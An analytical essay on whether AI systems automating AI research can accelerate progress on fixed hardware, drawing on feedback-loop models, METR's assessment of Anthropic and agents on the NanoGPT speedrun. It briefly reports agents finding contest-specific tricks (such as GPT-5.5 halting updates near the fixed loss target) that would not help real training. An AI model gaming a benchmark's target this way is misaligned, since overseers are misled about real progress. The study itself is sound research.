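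Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, so its results are not evidence against such acceleration. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. An appendix adds human researchers in a Cobb-Douglas product, and the forecasts barely change if the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute. But that version also lacks a feedback loop, because it has no automated researchers whose numbers grow with A.

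This model is hard to distinguish from the others using historical data. Compute, staff and capabilities all grew at fairly steady rates, so a model that attributes all progress to compute fits about as well as one that attributes half to labor.

### How strong the loop is today

The calculations so far assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. In their model, progress accelerates if

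r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They also assume that raising algorithmic efficiency by a factor of e (2.72) adds about 6.5 points, as raising training compute by that factor did for past models. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

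With r at 1, a better model has to increase research effort about as fast as effective compute. A gain of one point takes about 17% more effective compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with experience over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave roughly no benefit at the start. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably below 9%.

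An average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect at the end, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Their 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. If r is 1.4, the threshold falls to about 11%. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. But research effort is probably growing faster than threefold a year now that developers use so much compute to run coding agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

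The weight of experiments also affects this result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the effect of capability on effort, which is to ask how many more copies of an AI researcher a developer would accept in place of a better one. Older studies imply that one point of capability is worth about 15–30% more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers gives the gain in total effort. If running AI researchers took half the budget and experiments took the other half, one point would add 7.5–15% to total effort, and even the top of that range barely reaches the threshold. This estimate leaves out any extra experiments that better algorithms make possible, which would help if κ is low.

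### A second loop, and growth spurts

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop that could make up for a weak first one. They separate the efficiency of training models from the efficiency of running them. Capable models find faster ways to run models, so the same chips can do more automated research. Some of that research makes training more efficient, which makes the next model more capable.

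The strengths of both loops count toward the same threshold. If, hypothetically, the main loop has a strength of 0.8 and the inference loop 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone. This version leaves out experiments, but faster inference would help with them too, since rollouts and evaluations use so much of the compute.

They think the inference loop is weak for now. In tests, agents trying to speed up the NanoGPT run found some improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run added little. If extra automated research stops helping with training, the inference loop adds nothing, however efficient inference becomes.

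The loop can meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. If AI can improve only one of two parts whose compute use adds up, the loop weakens as that part improves. When both parts are equally efficient, a 1% gain in the improving part raises total efficiency by 0.5%. When that part is nine times as efficient as the other, the same gain adds only 0.1%. A growth spurt also ends when the improving part reaches its own ceiling, as hardware utilization would.

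A spurt could also be narrow. The loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, so models might keep getting better at optimizing algorithms without improving nearly as fast at other work.

### How long each round takes

The equation models progress as continuous, which leads to absurd results if acceleration continues. With κ at 0 and the numbers from Chan and colleagues, the eighteenth doubling takes less than a day and a half, and efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. They note that training runs can currently take three months or more.

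Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that when AI improves in rounds, its growth depends on the *generation time*, which is how long an improved system takes to produce the next improvement. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

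Efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially on fixed hardware. If each round takes three months and successive rounds multiply efficiency by two, three, four and so on, efficiency rises 120-fold in the first year and about 3,000-fold in the second.

Growth can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and even a small constant gain per round would be enough for infinite growth. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit.

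Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. A new way to make chips takes decades, and better pretraining takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Ord therefore expects growth in an explosion to speed up while automation shortens generation times, settle into a fast exponential when they can't get any shorter, and level off as the technology nears its limits. Self-sustaining acceleration would occur only in the first phase.

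Better algorithms can shorten the rounds, but only if the developer uses the gain to finish training sooner instead of training a better model. If κ is 1, better algorithms don't shorten useful tests. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson treat training time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles to an explosion, and suggest that efficiency gains could gradually shorten both training runs and experiments.

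### Published probabilities

Several forecasts put numbers on a fast acceleration, but they describe different events:

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2025) | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | After automation, more than 3 years of AI progress happen in under a year on fixed compute | about 60% |
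| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | The same, but with more than 10 years of progress | about 20% |
| AI experts surveyed by METR (2025) | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR (2025) | The same | 8% |

The first forecast comes from Davidson's Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, and he calls the numbers very tentative. If software improves threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain equals about ten and a half years of progress.

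The next two forecasts, from Forethought's Davidson and Houlden, are measured in years of *total* AI progress, which has come from both software and growing compute. They assume software accounts for half of the total, so three years of progress in one year on fixed chips would require six years' worth of software progress. Davidson's 100,000-fold gain equals about five years of total progress, which falls between the amounts in their two forecasts. His range of 10–40% is therefore roughly in line with their 60% and 20%.

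The METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, covered growth in effective compute, which includes hardware, so more chips could produce some of that speedup even if the loop could not sustain acceleration on fixed hardware. The survey also set a date, so a forecaster who expects automation only after 2029 could give a low probability and still believe the loop can sustain acceleration.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on diminishing returns favors acceleration and that the evidence on compute is mixed, but they give no probability. Epoch AI's Ho similarly calls the compute objection suggestive but based on shaky data, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome it. Both leave open how fast the number of useful experiments has to grow. In the Cobb-Douglas case with an r of 1.4, whether progress accelerates depends on whether κ is 0.25 or 0.75.

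## What automated research has shown so far

AI research can ease its own compute limit only if AI systems find ways to train or run models with less compute and developers then get more useful experiments out of the same chips. AI systems are already finding such savings. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20%. It is much harder to observe whether developers get more useful experiments from the same chips, because AI also speeds up research in ways that don't reduce the compute experiments need, such as writing code faster, and the leading companies keep adding chips.

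### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI's effect on a developer's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

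METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

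METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one point of progress a year. If the total rose from 2 points to 3.8 and compute still contributed 1, software would now contribute 2.8.

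A new training method can apparently double the pace of progress too, so a doubling doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems could do little research then. METR's baseline period falls almost entirely after that speedup.

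The published assessment can't show whether experiments came to need less compute. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

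### More chips or better researchers

Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles their compute in response, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, progress would rise only about 1.46-fold (2^0.55).

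Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives more of the argument. Splitting METR's 80% in the ratio 55 to 45 credits AI with 44% of the acceleration and R&D compute with 36%. The other 20% is unexplained. Tadepalli acknowledges that extra compute may become more expensive as a company buys more or takes it from other uses. The company would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But for AI to get 80% of the credit that the two share, the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

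The interviews fit this account. Barlark quotes one Anthropic researcher who says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. So AI seems to have increased the number of experiments at Anthropic, but by letting researchers set them up faster. With a fixed stock of chips, faster setup would stop helping once the chips were fully in use.

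METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to buy or reassign more chips. Efficiency gains might also contribute, but neither METR's 80% nor Tadepalli's 44% separates experiments made possible by extra chips from those made possible by better algorithms.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speedup counts only if it plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed it already.

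### How much faster researchers would have to be

Several people have estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. A higher estimate implies that other inputs, including experiments, matter more. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guesses that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about 8. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, which Redwood Research treats as a factor of about 40.

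In a Cobb-Douglas model, a speedup of x in labor multiplies progress by x^(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of experiments. Setting the result to 2 gives γ. But if half of all progress comes from growing training compute, which faster researchers can't change, software progress has to triple for the total to double, and γ is lower:

| Estimate | Researcher speedup needed | γ if all progress comes from research | γ if half comes from training compute |
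|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5× | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Redwood Research | 5× | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40× | 0.81 | 0.70 |

With an r of 1.4 and the rough κ of 0.78 from Barnett's data, progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if γ is below about 0.36. None of the estimates in the third column meet that condition, but two of the four in the last column do. The estimates are mostly guesses, and they mix two kinds of speedup, since making each researcher faster is not quite the same as adding researchers.

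### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of AI use inside the company, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

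That growth could explain the whole increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. About half of the 2025 total went to R&D, down from a larger share in 2024. If the 2024 share was 70%, a hypothetical figure, R&D compute still grew about threefold. With the same number of researchers, each could then have run about three times as many experiments of the same size without any gain in efficiency.

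The count can't reveal κ either, because it doesn't include the size of the experiments.

The same account gives much clearer evidence that AI now does much of the work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, their total working time had been less than the humans'. But in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

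OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists experiments among the outputs of research, alongside lines of code and benchmark scores. Experiments are an input, though, when the question is whether research is speeding up. A company could run twice as many and learn no more if agents use the extra experiments to test weak ideas.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes that companies track how much AI R&D AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. The allocation measure is the most relevant to the fixed-chip question, but it tracks only how much compute goes to each purpose. If each experiment needed half as much compute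 and researchers ran twice as many, the allocation would not change.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives clearer evidence because its hardware and target are fixed and anyone can check whether a change saves time. In July 2026, METR used it to compare AI agents with people by measuring each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

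To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The two had spent about 140 hours on improvements that totaled 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record and settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. METR gave each of six models access to 32 H100 chips for up to five days, with a budget of up to about $10,000 for tokens and experiments. It then reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, because training times and losses vary randomly, and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look better only by chance.

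GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real gains, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% gain.

The dollar figures depend heavily on that human rate. If people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The size of the agents' improvements is more certain, at only one or two typical human contributions. However, METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better than either would alone.

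The agents also used a lot of compute to find these savings. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors set 25 records between them, but each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and they mostly tested ideas on a single chip. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents made up for weaker ideas with more experiments, which is a poor strategy when chips are scarce. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste because the agents had all 32 chips available continuously. It thinks a better setup would lower the cost, but doubts that it would raise the largest speedup the agents could find.

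By a rough estimate, researchers would have to repeat the original training run about 1.3 million times to recover the compute used in such a search. Thirty-two chips running for five days provide 3,840 chip-hours, while the original run takes 0.19 chip-hours, so a 1.5% reduction saves about 0.003 chip-hours per run. In general, a search that uses C chip-hours and reduces later compute by a fraction s recovers its compute only after it has been applied to runs that would otherwise have used a total of C/s chip-hours.

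Savings found by AI have already shortened some later runs. METR started from record number 72, and at least one earlier record came from an AI system, so everyone who built on that record started from a slightly faster program.

The human records are more encouraging for the loop. As training time fell from three minutes to about one and a half, each further 1% reduction took about the same amount of labor. In the equation for research progress, this implies a β near zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find, whereas Chan and colleagues use a β of 1.01. METR doubts that the labor required would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are rough.

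Agents have done better on at least one other research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety project in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This shows that agents can turn compute into research results quickly, but not that their results reduced the compute needed for any later experiment.

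### Whether the improvements help larger models

The value of what agents find in small runs depends mostly on whether it also works on larger models. If it does, even a small saving can be worth a long search. Pretraining experiments for Olmo 3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, so a 1.5% saving on all of them would have been about 42,000 GPU-hours, eleven times the compute available to one of METR's agents.

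People have found improvements in the speedrun that transfer to other models. The Muon optimizer, for example, began there and spread to very large models. The agents' discoveries look less promising. The speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed them for METR, described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting, which amounts to speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

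Some changes would save time only in this contest. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saves calculations at the end but has no use in a run without a fixed target. It also found a faster way to prepare text for the chips, which was a real engineering improvement and which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the schedule by 60 steps and giving more of the remaining steps to the stage with the longest texts. It is unclear whether the same proportions would suit a larger model.

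Karpathy's 2026 project autoresearch has a coding agent repeatedly change and test a small training program. A post on daily.dev describes a version in which Claude Code used 16 chips to run about 910 experiments in eight hours, nine times as many as an agent testing one idea at a time on one chip would have run. Each of the 16 chips completed only a little over half as many experiments as the single chip would have, so the increase came from extra hardware rather than from reducing the compute each experiment needed.

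The extra chips improved the search by letting the agent test combinations of settings instead of changing one at a time. This led it to a wider model, which helped more than all the other tuning combined. That result may not carry over to larger runs, because the best model size depends on how much compute a run has, and these experiments took only a few minutes each. The agent also decided, without instructions, to screen ideas on H100 chips and confirm the best on faster H200s. A similar approach could save compute if an agent tested most ideas on small models and only the best on larger ones.

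### What developers do with saved compute

Even a gain that transfers adds experiments only if the developer uses the savings for experiments. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for experiments, 20 to run AI researchers and 30 to serve customers. An agent then finds a method that halves the compute every experiment needs, which frees 25 units:

| Use of the 25 units | Immediate effect | Effect on later research |
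|---|---|---|
| More experiments | Twice as many tests | More ideas tested |
| Larger experiments | The same number, with twice the effective compute | Results predict large runs better |
| A larger frontier run | A more capable model | Better AI researchers, but useful tests may have to grow |
| More AI researchers | 2.25 times as many | More ideas, but no more tests |
| More customers | 1.8 times as much service | None until the revenue buys chips |

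Only the first row is the effect Davidson describes. The use in the last row would not lead to any chip purchases if hardware were fixed. A company would probably combine several of these uses, and the best combination changes as AI improves. Automated researchers also run on chips, so developers now have a new reason to take compute away from experiments.

OpenAI is clearly using more compute this way. In July it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. According to the September figures, the median researcher was using over $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. At $2 per chip-hour, $7,000 would rent about 146 chips for a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but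 the heaviest users' agents may still occupy as many chips as a sizable experiment.

In August, OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for chips freed by a safety restriction. OpenAI had restricted where they could run its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

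Chips freed by better algorithms would probably not go unused either. But the chips in this case became available because of a restriction, and researchers may have used them for work they considered less valuable. The figures also don't show whether researchers ran more tests or larger ones on other models.

### Why no one has tested the fixed-hardware case

All this evidence comes from companies whose chip supplies are growing quickly. If a company's researchers run three times as many experiments as last year, with three times the experiment compute and algorithms that are 1.6 times as efficient, then the effective compute of each experiment must also have grown 1.6-fold (N = K · a_e / S). Useful tests may have to get larger as algorithms improve, in which case the efficiency gains would add no experiments on fixed chips. Or researchers may have run larger tests than they needed because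 they had plenty of chips.

Subtracting the growth in compute afterward doesn't solve the problem, because a growing supply of chips also affects which methods researchers look for. Tadepalli also argues that companies give researchers more chips when AI makes them more productive. Chip supply and productivity therefore rise together, which makes it hard to determine statistically which one caused the progress.

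A randomized trial that assigned labor and compute to research teams would avoid this, but the differences between teams would have to be large. If labor and experiments have equal weight, these are the predicted gains from adding only labor under the Cobb-Douglas formula and under the stronger complements that Epoch AI's researchers assumed:

| Increase in labor | Pace with Cobb-Douglas | Pace with a ρ of −0.4 |
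|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.38× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.9× |

Doubling the number of researchers could hardly distinguish the two, even in a precise experiment. A hundredfold increase could, and automated research makes that trial practical for the first time, because a company can assign a team 100 times as many agents but not 100 times as many people. The results would depend on how good the agents' ideas were, and the agents' tokens would need a separate budget so that the compute for experiments stayed fixed.

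To test whether efficiency gains speed up later research, the company would also have to let agents use their own discoveries. One group could work on a fixed cluster for several months and apply every improvement to its later experiments, while a second group kept using the original recipe for its tests. If the first group's progress accelerated relative to the second's, the likely reason would be that its experiments needed less compute. The company would also have to try the discoveries on larger models, because the agents could score well by tuning everything to the small one.

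METR suggests two further studies. The first would measure expenditure horizons on several hard optimization problems to see whether the speedrun is typical. The second would randomly give some people AI assistance to see how much people and agents achieve together. METR calls the second very informative but difficult to organize.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. They can do this only while other companies hold a large part of the supply, so within a few years their growth may depend much more closely on how many chips the world produces. If their chip supplies then grew more slowly while algorithmic progress held steady, that would be rough evidence that researchers could get more from each chip.
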